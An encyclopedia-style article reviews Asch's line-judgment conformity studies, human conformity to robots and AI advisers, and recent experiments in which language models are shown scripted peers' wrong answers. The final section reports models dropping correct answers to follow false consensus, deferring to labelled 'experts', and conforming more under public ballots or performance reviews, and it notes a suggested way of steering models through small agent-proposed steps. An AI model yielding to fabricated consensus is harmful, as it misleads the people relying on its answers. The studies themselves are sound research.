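# Asch conformity experiments with robots, language models and human–AI groups

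## Asch's line-judgment experiments and what they measured

The Asch conformity experiments are a series of social psychology studies that Solomon Asch of Swarthmore College carried out in the early 1950s. Asch put one person in a group whose other members had secretly agreed to give wrong answers to an easy question, and counted how often that person went along with them. About a third of the subjects' answers were wrong. This is often misreported as a third of people denying what they can plainly see, but some subjects gave many wrong answers and others gave none, and their reasons differed. Psychologists call the design the Asch paradigm and have repeated it more than a hundred times. Researchers have since replaced the group with robots and the subject with language models.

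### The procedure

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the method in full. Seven to nine male students sat in two rows of a classroom for what the experimenter introduced as a task in judging lengths. The experimenter stood two cards on the blackboard ledge. One showed a single black line, the standard, and the other showed three lines numbered 1 to 3, one of which was exactly as long as the standard. The students called out the number of the matching line in the order they were seated.

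All but one member of the group were confederates, who gave answers the experimenter had set in advance. They left the next-to-last seat empty for the real subject, so he heard every answer except one before giving his own. The confederates spoke firmly but did not argue with him, stare at him or feign surprise. The experimenter wrote down every answer without comment.

The 18 trials took about 20 minutes. On six of them, including the first two, the confederates answered correctly, which made them look trustworthy. On each of the other 12, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that differed from the standard by 3/4 of an inch to 1 3/4 inches.

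A control group of 37 students judged the same lines without any pressure, each writing his answers on a form. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes at all, and the group as a whole erred on 0.7% of the critical comparisons. The whole design rests on this number. People on their own almost never get these lines wrong, so the group must be responsible for nearly all the errors that people make in its company. A conformity rate, the share of critical trials on which the subject gives the group's wrong answer, means little until one knows how often people err alone. (Asch in fact counted every error on a critical trial, including any where the subject settled on the other wrong line.)

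### The results, and why there are two headline figures

The 123 subjects in the monograph erred on 36.8% of critical trials. *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (Asch, 1951) is the source of the figure of about 32% that also appears in the literature. Over 12 critical trials, 36.8% is 4.4 errors per person and 32% is about 3.8.

The two figures come from two stages of one research programme. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996), a statistical review of experiments that used Asch's task, describes the 1951 chapter as the initial results of the work that the monograph covers in full. The chapter had 50 subjects under group pressure and the monograph 123. Later writers sometimes mix up the two. For example, *Conformity*, a textbook chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, attributes the 32% to the 123 students. The difference between the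 figures matters little, because individuals varied so widely that samples of this size can easily end up five points apart by chance. For an earlier experiment of Asch's, Bond and Smith put the margin of error at ten points either way.

The variation between people is more interesting than the average. In the monograph, 29 of the 123 subjects gave no wrong answers on the 12 critical trials, while 35 gave eight or more, including six who were wrong every time. The median was three wrong answers. So 94 people yielded at least once and 117 defied the group at least once, and a writer can make the same data sound alarming or reassuring by citing only one of these numbers.

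Error rates also depended on the lines being compared, so any single conformity rate is an average over quite different items. Errors ranged from 17.1% on the first critical trial to 54.5% on the fourth, where subjects had to match an 8-inch line. Asch repeated every comparison in the second half of the session, and 51% of subjects made errors on the fourth one. The error rate on the first roughly doubled, to 35%, perhaps because some subjects needed more than one disagreement before they gave way.

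### What Asch changed

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reported several variations that later experimenters have copied. He began with the size of the opposition:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on critical trials | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

In Asch's experiments, three opponents had about as much effect as fifteen, and over a third of the experiments that Bond and Smith collected use exactly three. But when they fitted curves to the American studies, a straight line did as well as a curve that levels off, so the levelling-off is less certain than Asch's results suggest.

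The majority's unanimity mattered more than its size. When Asch gave some subjects an ally, another group member who answered correctly, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Adetula and colleagues give an even lower error rate of 5% with an ally. Subjects felt warmly towards the ally but denied that he had led them to answer independently.

To test whether the ally helped because he was right or merely because he disagreed with the rest, Asch had a confederate dissent with a different wrong answer. Errors fell even though this dissenter was also wrong. When he chose a line further from the standard than the group's choice, errors dropped to 9%, about as low as with a truthful ally. When he chose a line closer to the standard than the group's, errors fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were milder ones like his.

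With an ally's support, 18 of 27 subjects were completely independent over the first six trials. When the ally then joined the majority, the subjects' errors rose to about the level of those who had faced a unanimous group throughout. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room for an appointment with the dean.

Asch also tried and failed to find an error so large that nobody would go along with it. Some subjects still yielded when the lines differed by seven inches. Across the American studies, Bond and Smith found more conformity when the group's answer was closer to the truth.

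### Why people yielded

Asch interviewed every subject right after the session. Some who yielded had quickly concluded, "I am wrong, they are right." Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others thought the disagreement revealed a general defect in themselves, which they felt they had to hide. Many suspected that the confederates were following the first speaker like sheep, or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. Every subject who yielded underestimated how often he had done it. Some independent subjects trusted their eyes, while others came to believe that the group was right but still felt obliged to report what they saw.

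Psychologists still describe these motives using terms from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", as when a subject decides that his eyes must be at fault. Normative influence is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", whatever one privately believes, as when a subject knows the answer but goes along with the group because he does not want to stand out.

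They also tried to separate the two. Their subjects, students at New York University, each faced a majority of three and judged one series of lines in view and another from memory, with 24 critical trials in all. Some sat face to face with confederates. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and saw lights that supposedly showed the other participants' answers. If fear of standing out drives conformity, the partitions should remove much of it. Average errors fell modestly, from 7.08 to 5.92, and hardly changed when the lines were in view (3.00 against 2.77). Asch also found less conformity when subjects wrote their answers privately.

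This appears to favour informational influence, since people in partitioned booths still erred far more often than Asch's controls. But each of these conditions had only 13 people, and Deutsch and Gerard admitted that many in the booths had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. Two other results from the same study point to normative influence. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, average errors in the booths doubled to 12.47, although each error hurt the group's chances, and seven of the 15 subjects spontaneously mentioned feeling obliged to the others. And when subjects in the face-to-face condition first wrote their own answer on a sheet that nobody would collect, average errors fell from 7.08 to 1.67. Forming a judgment before hearing the group's can evidently matter more than whether anyone is watching.

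Paying people for accuracy is another way to separate the motives. Someone who knows the right answer but hides it should stop hiding it when paid to be accurate, while someone who sincerely treats the group as evidence should keep following it, perhaps more closely. Baron and colleagues found both patterns in an experiment on eyewitness identification, which Franzen and Mader summarise in *The power of social influence*. A cash prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, and raised it when the task was hard. The sample was small (90 people across four conditions), but the result is consistent with normative influence dominating on easy questions and informational influence on hard ones.

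### Sheep, or people in an awkward spot

Both kinds of influence explain why people gave wrong answers, but Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer argued in 2006 that disagreement, the more common response, also needs explaining. In their account, which *Rethinking conformity and imitation* (Hodges, 2014) restates, the subject tries to honour three values at once. He honours truth by saying what he sees, trust by staying open to further dealings with people who see something else, and social solidarity by showing that he takes their views seriously. The typical subject dissented nine times and agreed three times. Hodges and Geyer read this as a reasonable way to balance these values, because nine dissents leave no doubt about what he sees and the occasional agreement signals that he has not dismissed the others.

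Hodges and Geyer's reading accounts for the mixture of answers, which the usual explanations mostly ignore. It also fits the fact that three errors was the most common score after zero (17 people). But the scores ranged from zero to 12, with another 13 people at exactly eight, and Hodges and Geyer fitted their reading to data that were already fifty years old. The interviews fit this reading less well too. People who spoke of hiding a personal defect, and who did not realise how often they had agreed, do not sound as if they were sending a tactful signal. Hodges replies that the balancing is almost certainly not a conscious strategy, which may be true but makes the idea hard to test.

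On critical trials, subjects answered correctly 63.2% of the time, speaking aloud against a unanimous group, which fits poorly with the picture of them as sheep. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that the results arguably show people's willingness to defy a majority. Asch himself thought the lines had influenced subjects' answers more than the group had.

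### Whether the effect still holds

Asch's conformity effect replicates, though it is somewhat smaller on average. Bond and Smith gathered 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. Error rates ranged from 0% to 60% and averaged 29%, or 25% in experiments that used Asch's original line stimuli and live confederates. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Conformity was higher among women and in countries with more collectivist values, and in the American studies it was lower when the majority belonged to an out-group, one the subject did not identify with. The studies differed in many other ways, however, and the factors Bond and Smith coded explained less than a fifth of the variation among the American studies.

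Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern in 2021, with 210 students, five confederates per group and six critical trials out of ten. They analysed 202 people after exclusions, three of which were for recognising the experiment or suspecting confederates. Subjects erred on 33% of critical trials without a financial incentive and on 25% when they earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

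The 33% error rate nearly matches Asch's, but nobody in the Swiss study judged the lines alone, and six of the ten comparisons were deliberately harder. Some of the errors may therefore be ordinary misjudgments. The gap between paid and unpaid subjects is more reliable because Franzen and Mader assigned people to the two conditions at random, but the money may have made people look more carefully as well as speak more freely.

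Franzen and Mader also report 38% conformity on political opinions, which is not comparable to the 33% for line judgments. In some groups the confederates all said yes to a question, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and in others they all said no. Of the subjects who heard yes, 72% also said yes, compared with 29% of those who heard no. The 38% is the average of such gaps over five questions, in percentage points. It combines the effects of a unanimous yes and a unanimous no, which can't be separated because no comparison group answered alone. If the two effects were equal, a unanimous group moved opinion by about 19 points. That is still a large effect for five strangers who offered no arguments, though the statements were mild and, as Franzen and Mader point out, the subjects may rarely have thought about them before.

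## People facing groups of robots and panels of AI advisers

Asch's subjects had good reason to take the other students' answers seriously, since those students could see the cards as well as they could. An adult who disagrees with three small robots about the length of a line has no particular reason to trust the robots' vision and risks little embarrassment. If adults conformed even then, conformity would look close to a reflex. So far they mostly have not conformed when judging lines, but they do follow robots on harder questions, and they follow AI advisers too.

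### Adults and robots

In *A peer pressure experiment*, Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues (2014) put adults in a group with either four people or four Nao robots, which are humanoid and 58 cm tall. The robots wore different outfits and spoke in recorded human voices. Adults yielded to the human confederates but not to the robots, whether the lines were easy or hard to tell apart.

*Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016), from the same team, describes a language task alongside the line-judgment task. Each member of the group read out a different verb and gave its past tense, and the four confederates always used the regular *-ed* ending, even for verbs such as *run*. Subjects copied the ending from people but not from robots, although the robots repeated it just as often, so repetition alone can't explain the imitation.

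Shiomi and Hagita (2016), in *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?*, suspected that four robots were too few, so they used six, each 28 cm tall. Twenty adults, 18 of whom were included in the analysis, judged lines alone, after the robots answered one by one, and after the robots answered in unison. Participants felt more pressure when the robots answered in unison, but the average rating was still below the middle of the scale, and several people called the robots cute.

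Shiomi and Hagita found no significant conformity, but their test was weak. They compared the two robot conditions with each other, not with people answering alone, so they would have missed any influence equally strong in both. People made somewhat more errors after the chorus than alone (p = 0.07). The task was also much harder than Asch's, because the lines differed by only 1 to 3 mm and subjects sat 1.8 metres away.

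### A game with no obvious answer

Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, thought the line task itself was the problem. They borrowed Hodges and Geyer's idea that people weigh truth against trust. When the lines are easy to judge, people can see the right answer and aren't sure they trust the robots, so they don't go along with them. They might do so when a question has no obvious answer.

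The 30 subjects played a picture game with three MyKeepon robots, 15 cm toys shaped like snowmen. In each round, the subject looked at six whimsical drawings and picked the one that best fitted a word such as "irony". Half the subjects then saw how many players had chosen each card before giving a final answer. The other half, the control group, could also change their answer but didn't see anyone's choice. In six critical rounds out of 20, the software had all three robots pick a card that was reasonable but different from the subject's. Subjects who saw the counts switched in 29% of critical rounds, compared with 6% in the control group.

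Each round ended with a "correct" answer. Subjects who had switched and turned out right switched again in the next critical round 55% of the time. Those who had switched and turned out wrong did so 29% of the time, about as often as people who had not switched before. Of the people whom the robots misled, 56% never followed them again. The group had only 15 people, so these percentages are based on few decisions, but they are what we would expect if people treated the robots' answers as evidence.

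Other details suggest informational influence. When asked why they had changed their answers, 69% of the group credited the robots' intelligence or their numbers, and nobody mentioned pressure. On one critical round, every subject had first picked the same card for the word "control", a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched. Normative influence may still have played a part, because these subjects rated the pressure they felt higher than the control group did, and those who felt more pressure switched more often.

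Salomons and colleagues compare their 29% with Asch's 37%, but the two numbers measure different things. Asch's confederates were wrong on every critical trial, while the robots were right in half of the critical rounds. Switching to the robots' answer was therefore reasonable, and may be closer to taking advice than to yielding to group pressure.

### Vollmer's experiments with adults and children

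Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, returned to Asch's line task, showing his line lengths on a television screen and keeping his 18 trials, 12 of them critical. Three Nao robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop sat at the table with the subject, who always answered last. Each robot turned towards the screen, paused, spoke its answer and sometimes looked at the subject for a second and a half. The experimenter made eye contact with the robots and used their names, as one would with people.

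Sixty adults took part, 20 of them alone, 20 with three human confederates and 20 with the robots. In a second experiment, at a primary school, 21 children aged 7 to 9 answered alone and 22 answered with the robots. The paper's test statistics imply these numbers of correct answers on critical trials:

| | Alone | With three robots | With three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 238 of 240 (99.2%) | 234 of 240 (97.5%) | 205 of 240 (85.4%) |
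| Children | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 199 of 264 (75.4%) | no such group |

Adults yielded to people, though much less than Asch's students did. They erred on 15% of critical trials, compared with 32% when Asch used three confederates. With the robots they made six errors instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On critical trials, where the robots answered wrongly, children's errors rose from 13% when alone to 25% with the robots. On the other six trials, where the robots answered correctly, the children did no worse than children who were alone, so the robots had not simply distracted them. Of the 65 errors on critical trials, 48 (74%) matched the robots' answer. Each trial offered two wrong lines, so random errors would have matched about half the time, or somewhat more if the robots' line was the more tempting one.

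The 74% is a share of wrong answers, although some press coverage reported that 74% of the children conformed. The conformity rate was 18% (48 of 264 critical trials), and the children would have made some of those errors anyway.

### Do children conform and adults resist?

The paper's title implies a difference between children and adults, which Vollmer and colleagues did not test directly. Children's error rate rose by 11 percentage points and adults' by under two, but adults' errors tripled while children's did not quite double. The adults' increase was only from two errors to six, which is too small to rely on, so we can learn little from the adult data about the size of the gap.

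The evidence about the children is also weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.002 suggests. The reported margin of error matches a calculation that treats all 516 critical answers as independent, although they came from only 43 children. If these children varied as much as Asch's subjects did, a few very compliant children could account for much of the result.

It is unclear why the children conformed. Nobody ran the experiment with child confederates, which is hard because the children have to act convincingly, so the results don't show whether robots influence children more or less than other children would. The children may also have deferred to the adult experimenter, who had brought the robots and treated them as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that robots usually belong to someone and may pass on their owner's authority outside the laboratory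 too. That seems right, but it makes the result partly about adults' influence on children.

The lines were also harder for the children to judge. Children who answered alone were wrong on 13% of critical trials, compared with under 1% for adults. A child who is unsure of the answer has a reason to listen to anyone, even robots. So the children may have conformed more than the adults partly because they were less certain, and their conformity may be more informational than the paper assumes.

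The robots' size is another possible explanation. In Bielefeld University's press release *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer suggests that children may be more likely to see a Nao as being on their own level. The team put the robots on plastic boxes for the adults to keep the difference in face height about the same as for the children, but the robots were still small. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with adult-sized robots.

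### Computers as social actors

Vollmer and colleagues designed the study to test the computers-as-social-actors hypothesis, which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed in the 1990s. It holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines, whatever they consciously believe about them. In one supporting experiment, people rated a computer more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when they gave it on a different machine, as if they were being polite to the first computer.

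Three robots that agreed did not influence adults as much as three people did, and Brandstetter's team had found the same. This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, that the response is automatic and universal. Vollmer and colleagues propose a refinement, in which adults can inhibit the influence of robots but not that of people. Inhibition implies that adults felt pressure from the robots and resisted it, but the experiment did not measure such pressure, and they may have felt none.

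A weaker form of the hypothesis still easily fits the evidence. People can treat a robot as social without treating it as one of their own, and Bond and Smith's review found that Americans also yield less to human majorities from an out-group. Agreeing with a machine's wrong answer about the length of a line is also harder than being polite to it, because it means saying something one can see is false.

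### Panels of AI advisers

Most people consult an AI system because they don't know the answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied this situation with 348 online workers in Japan. Each worker did one of three tasks, judging in 50 real cases whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000, whether a Florida defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They gave a first answer, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer.

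The AI advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort a case by a series of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o, a language model, turned the main factors behind each tree's prediction into a short explanation. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), slightly better than people's first answers, which were right 64% of the time.

The self-reliance rate is how often a person who was right at first keeps that answer when the AI advice is wrong. With several advisers, "the advice" means the majority's answer. The table sets it beside the opposite measure, how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, for panels of three:

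| Task | Self-reliance, unanimous panel | Self-reliance, split panel | Switch to correct advice, unanimous panel | Switch to correct advice, split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Reoffending | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Dating | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

When the advisers were unanimous and wrong, people abandoned most of their correct answers. On income, they kept only about one in five. But unanimous advisers who were right also corrected far more mistakes. When people initially disagreed with the panel, their final answers were right 53–57% of the time if it was unanimous and 47–51% if it was split. Tsuchiya and Baba describe the unanimous case as overreliance, which fits the cases where the panel was wrong, but across all the disagreements, listening to a unanimous panel did not make people less accurate.

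The figures in the table come from 29 or 30 people per task, not from 348. Many of them probably met very few cases where they were right and all three advisers were wrong. On the reoffending task, the self-reliance rate has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.51, which is about as large as it can be and suggests that most people kept either all of their correct answers or none.

A bigger problem is that unanimity was not assigned at random. The trees agreed when the profile pointed clearly one way, so the cases with unanimous advice differed from those with split advice. A profile that all three trees get wrong may also leave a person less sure of a correct first answer. Some of the gap between 0.21 and 0.60 could therefore come from differences between the cases rather than from the trees' agreement. An experiment that showed people the same case with different scripted advice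 would separate the two effects.

When one adviser in a panel of five dissented, people switched to the majority's answer less often than when the panel was unanimous, both on the reoffending task (38% against 67%) and on the dating task (42% against 65%). Each task had only two possible answers, so an adviser who dissented from a wrong majority was right, like the ally in Asch's experiments. Asch's subjects also conformed less when they had an ally. It is less clear that the dissenter protected correct answers in particular, because the self-reliance rate on the reoffending task was, if anything, slightly lower with one dissenter than with none (0.50 against 0.58).

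People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on the income task (74% against 71%) and the dating task, but the difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some panels human faces, names and a chatty tone, which changed neither accuracy nor how much people relied on the advice. If people were yielding to social pressure, one might expect them to yield more to a friendlier, more human panel. People also rated the pressure they felt as low, mostly between 1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6.

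### Opinions, facts and a lone dissenter

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier suggested nearly the reverse, that groups of AI agents create pressure without seeming more credible. In the study, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. Participants in all three conditions read the same arguments, so only the number of speakers differed. When the chatbots disagreed with them, people who talked with three moved about half a point towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked with one moved slightly away from it. Five chatbots had no more effect than three.

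People reported more pressure to agree as the group grew, but they did not find the arguments more convincing. One participant compared the five chatbots to a high-school clique, "mean girls but with AI". Song and colleagues suggest that people see several agents as one system repeating itself, so agreement between them proves nothing. They also suggest that five opponents felt coercive enough to provoke resistance. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The pressure was not overwhelming, since only six of the 30 people who faced five chatbots said in their own words that they had felt any.

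The type of question may explain the difference. Someone's income is a fact that a chatbot could have, whereas whether self-driving cars should be on the road is a matter of judgment. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, compared the two types directly. Each of their 127 subjects discussed one factual statement, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and one value statement, such as whether customers must always tip. They did so with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds, and rated their agreement on a slider from −50 to +50.

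How many agents agreed or disagreed with people hardly affected their opinions on value statements. On factual statements, opinions moved most when all three agents disagreed with the person, but not consistently towards the agents. About a quarter of these subjects were closer to the agents' side after every round than they had been at the start, 17% were further from it after every round, and the rest moved in both directions. About 46% switched sides on the question at least once, compared with 12% on value statements.

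In another condition, only one agent opposed the subject while the other two took the subject's side, making the lone dissenter the reverse of Asch's ally. Lee and Lee report smaller movements than with three opponents. But in their fitted model, the average opinion on factual statements moved about 13 points towards the lone dissenter and about 12 points towards three united opponents. This suggests that the agents persuaded people at least as much by their arguments as by their number. The opposing agents argued against whatever the subject had said first, so they argued for the truth whenever the subject was wrong. Much of the movement may therefore have been people learning something.

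### Why people resist on lines and follow when unsure

The two bodies of work are consistent if machines have mostly informational influence on adults. An adult who can see which line matches learns nothing from a robot that names another one, and feels little need to please it. Someone guessing a stranger's income from a short profile can learn much more from a second opinion, and from a third that agrees with it.

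Doubt about one's own answer cannot be enough to make people conform, because adults in Brandstetter's study were also unsure about the hard lines and still ignored the robots. People probably also need some reason to think that the machine knows better. A toy-sized robot has no obvious advantage at judging lengths, but an adviser that cites someone's education and working hours at least looks as if it has one. People switched to the panel's answer more readily on income than on dating, where one participant complained that the AI "judged mechanically". One of Salomons's subjects went along with the robots at first because they seemed likely to be good at the game, and stopped when they turned out not to be.

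No single experiment has varied both the difficulty of the question and the apparent competence of the machine, so this explanation depends on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways. One of those differences strengthens the explanation. Salomons's subjects and Tsuchiya and Baba's conformed even though they had all committed to an answer before seeing anyone else's, which sharply reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. The people who judged lines beside robots did not conform, even though they had made no such commitment.

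## Language models shown the answers of scripted peers

Researchers have also run Asch's experiment with a language model as the subject. Like people facing machines, models follow the group mostly when its answer could be right. But the wording of the prompt and the choice of questions matter so much that no single conformity rate describes a model.

### The method

The peers in these experiments exist only as text. A researcher asks the model a question on its own, then asks again in a prompt that also lists other participants' answers, which the researcher has made up. A short prompt of this kind might read:

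> Which planet is closest to the Sun?
>
> A: Venus, B: Mercury, C: Mars, D: Earth
>
> Seven other participants have already answered: C, C, C, C, C, C, C.
>
> Reply with one letter only.

A model that picks B alone and C here has conformed.

Weng, Chen and Wang's *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, which tested 11 models on 3,299 reasoning questions with six scripted peers. When the peers all gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o got wrong 24% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. This rose to 38% when the peers had been right in earlier rounds. When the peers were instead wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last one, the largest Llama 3.1 model gave up 43% of its correct answers. Weng and colleagues include this in their conformity rates, but a model that drops a right answer after six peers have repeated it is, if anything, relying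 on them less.

Scripted peers can't argue or change their minds. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) say in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that this matters little, because a model also receives the answers of real AI agents as text in its prompt. That seems right for a single round of answers. Scripting also lets the experimenter change one thing at a time.

### Choosing between words that both fit

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had the models fill in a missing word because language models learn by predicting words, and they wanted a task as natural for a model as judging lines is for people. One of their ten sentences is about a student who has studied for weeks but still has a feeling of ______ at the sight of trigonometry in an exam.

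Each model first filled each blank 100 times without being given any options. Any word it wrote at least five times counted as one it already used. A separate model then supplied three words that the first model had never written. One was close in meaning to the first model's most frequent word, one was moderately close and one was distant. For the trigonometry sentence, GPT-6 Sol's most frequent word was "dread", and the unused words were "anxiety", "unease" and "excitement".

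The model then answered multiple-choice questions that offered two of these words and two distant fillers. It answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times each with one, two, five and ten peers. The peers all picked whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often when alone.

The conformity shift is the share of answers that match the peers' word when the model sees their answers, minus the share that match it when the model answers alone. Suppose a model alone picks "calm" 80 times out of 100 and "composed" 20 times. After ten peers all say "composed", the model picks it 65 times out of 100, so the conformity shift is 65% − 20% = 45 percentage points.

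These are the averages with ten peers, for questions that paired the model's favourite word with another:

| The other word | Average conformity shift | Questions with a significant rise at some group size |
|---|---|---|
| One the model already used | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| Unused, near in meaning | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| Unused, moderately near | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| Unused, distant | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

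All six models conformed. For words they already used, the shift with ten peers ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average shift for these words grew from 22 points with one peer to 49 with ten, and nearly all of the increase came by the fifth peer. GPT-6 Sol conformed less with ten peers than with five. In one unusual case, a model chose "deserted" 43% of the time when alone but almost never when five peers recommended it.

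These shifts are large, but they hardly made the models' answers worse. "Calm" and "composed" are both good answers, so a model with no strong preference has little reason not to give the one its peers gave. The distant words are the closest match to Asch's wrong lines, because many of them make the sentence nonsensical. When ten peers unanimously gave a distant word, they had almost no effect on any model.

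Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could instead lead a model astray through a series of small, plausible steps, each proposed by a few agents. This fits their results, but they did not test it.

### Questions with a right answer

Soffer and colleagues used questions on which the peers were definitely wrong. They tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's lines, drawn as rows of equals signs. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. When seven unlabelled peers then gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time on average.

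Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that other models also found hardest. This looks like informational influence, and it may be sensible. Suppose a question has two options, and seven peers each independently have a 60% chance of getting it right. If all seven agree, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)⁷, or about 17 to 1. A model should then keep its own answer only if it would otherwise give that answer a probability above about 94%. Real peers often make the same mistakes, which weakens the evidence, but a prompt that lists only the peers' answers doesn't show whether this is the case.

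Some of the 13.3% may reflect guessing rather than conformity. A model that guesses on a three-option question will be right a third of the time, and Soffer and colleagues would then count the question as one it could solve. The conformity rate was above 32% in 14 of the 108 combinations of model and task, and in these the model had typically solved only about half of the questions alone.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, largely avoided this problem. They showed 12 open models pictures of lines, coloured squares or boxes of dots, and asked which of two options matched a reference. They kept only pictures on which the model was practically certain to answer correctly when alone. The models still conformed, and some gave the wrong answer nearly every time when shown ten wrong peers.

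This is the closest that models have come to Asch's result. It is hard to reconcile with the finding that distant words did not sway frontier models, but Bellina's models were older and smaller, and comparing pictures is probably less natural for models than choosing words. Even among picture comparisons that a model could solve alone, conformity rose steeply as the two options became harder to tell apart.

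Bellina and colleagues designed their study around the psychologist Bibb Latané's social impact theory, which says that a group's influence on a person grows with its number, its strength (such as authority or expertise) and its immediacy (how close it is to the person). The models' behaviour broadly fitted all three predictions. Most models conformed more as the group grew, up to ten peers, whereas Asch found that conformity levelled off. They followed scientists and judges more than children or chatbots, and followed peers less when the prompt said the peers were far away or had answered long ago. But a scientist's answer is also better evidence than a child's, so a model that only weighed evidence would show some of the same pattern.

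Language models' tendency to repeat whatever their prompt repeats can't fully explain why they conform. Ten repetitions of a distant word had no effect on the frontier models, and changing who the peers are changes the conformity rate even when their answers stay the same.

### Own group, outsiders and experts

Soffer and colleagues told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the peers as members or outsiders. They used three divisions: AI assistants and humans, the model's own family and GPT models, and a meaningless split into Group Blue and Group Green. In some conditions one of the seven peers was an ally who gave the correct answer. The conformity rates, averaged over the three divisions, were:

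| Who gives the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Outsiders | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The models followed the wrong answers of unlabelled peers 13.3% of the time. They followed peers from their own group slightly more often, and outsiders less often by a larger margin. The drop for outsiders was largest when the groups were meaningless colours, with the models following outsiders' wrong answers only 4.2% of the time. Because a peer's colour has no bearing on whether its answer is likely to be right, this is good evidence that the models were not just weighing evidence.

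People show the same pattern more strongly. According to Soffer and colleagues, conformity in a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues was 58% with the subject's own group and 8% with outsiders, against a baseline of 32%.

The models' response to an ally looks much less human. One ally cut the errors of Asch's subjects to about a quarter, but an unlabelled ally left the models' average conformity almost unchanged, at 14.1%. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, and five of the smaller ones conformed more. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct outsider increased conformity. Perhaps a lone outsider draws attention to a group division that is easy to ignore when everyone shares the same label.

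Other studies differ on whether an ally reduces conformity. Bellina and colleagues found that conformity fell markedly when only a fifth of the peers answered correctly, but one of the models Weng tested conformed more when a single peer dissented.

Expertise influences language models more than group membership does. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the unanimous answer of up to nine friends, human experts or other language models. On reading questions, the models followed nine wrong experts 36.5% of the time and nine wrong language models 16.0% of the time. They got 10–12% of these questions wrong with no peers, so the other language models raised their error rate by only about five percentage points.

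Bajaj and Tiganj's models followed friends no more than they followed other language models, so the word "expert" seems to have influenced them rather than the word "human", though the study had no expert AIs for comparison. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Soffer's finding that models side with fellow AIs.

Models' stated trust is also a poor guide to their choices. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to pick the algorithm when they had to bet on one of them.

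### Is it social pressure?

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on who will see it, which it shouldn't if models treat peers only as evidence. They used a question with no right answer, whether a group should display an apple or a banana. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and listed peers who preferred the other. One sentence in the prompt made the ballot either secret or public.

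Five of the six models conformed more when the peers had seen the room, which gave the models a reason to trust the peers' judgment. Four of the six also conformed more when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public ballot, but it did respond when the vote would count towards its performance review or when it would keep working with the same people. Bellina and colleagues likewise found that most of their models conformed more when told that other participants would see their answers.

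So models respond to some of the same cues that produce normative influence in people. That does not mean they feel pressure, and Rajasekaran and Vasileiou explicitly avoid claiming that they do. A model's training data includes many stories in which people conform before a performance review, and the model may be reproducing that pattern. It may also treat the extra sentence as a hint about what the user wants.

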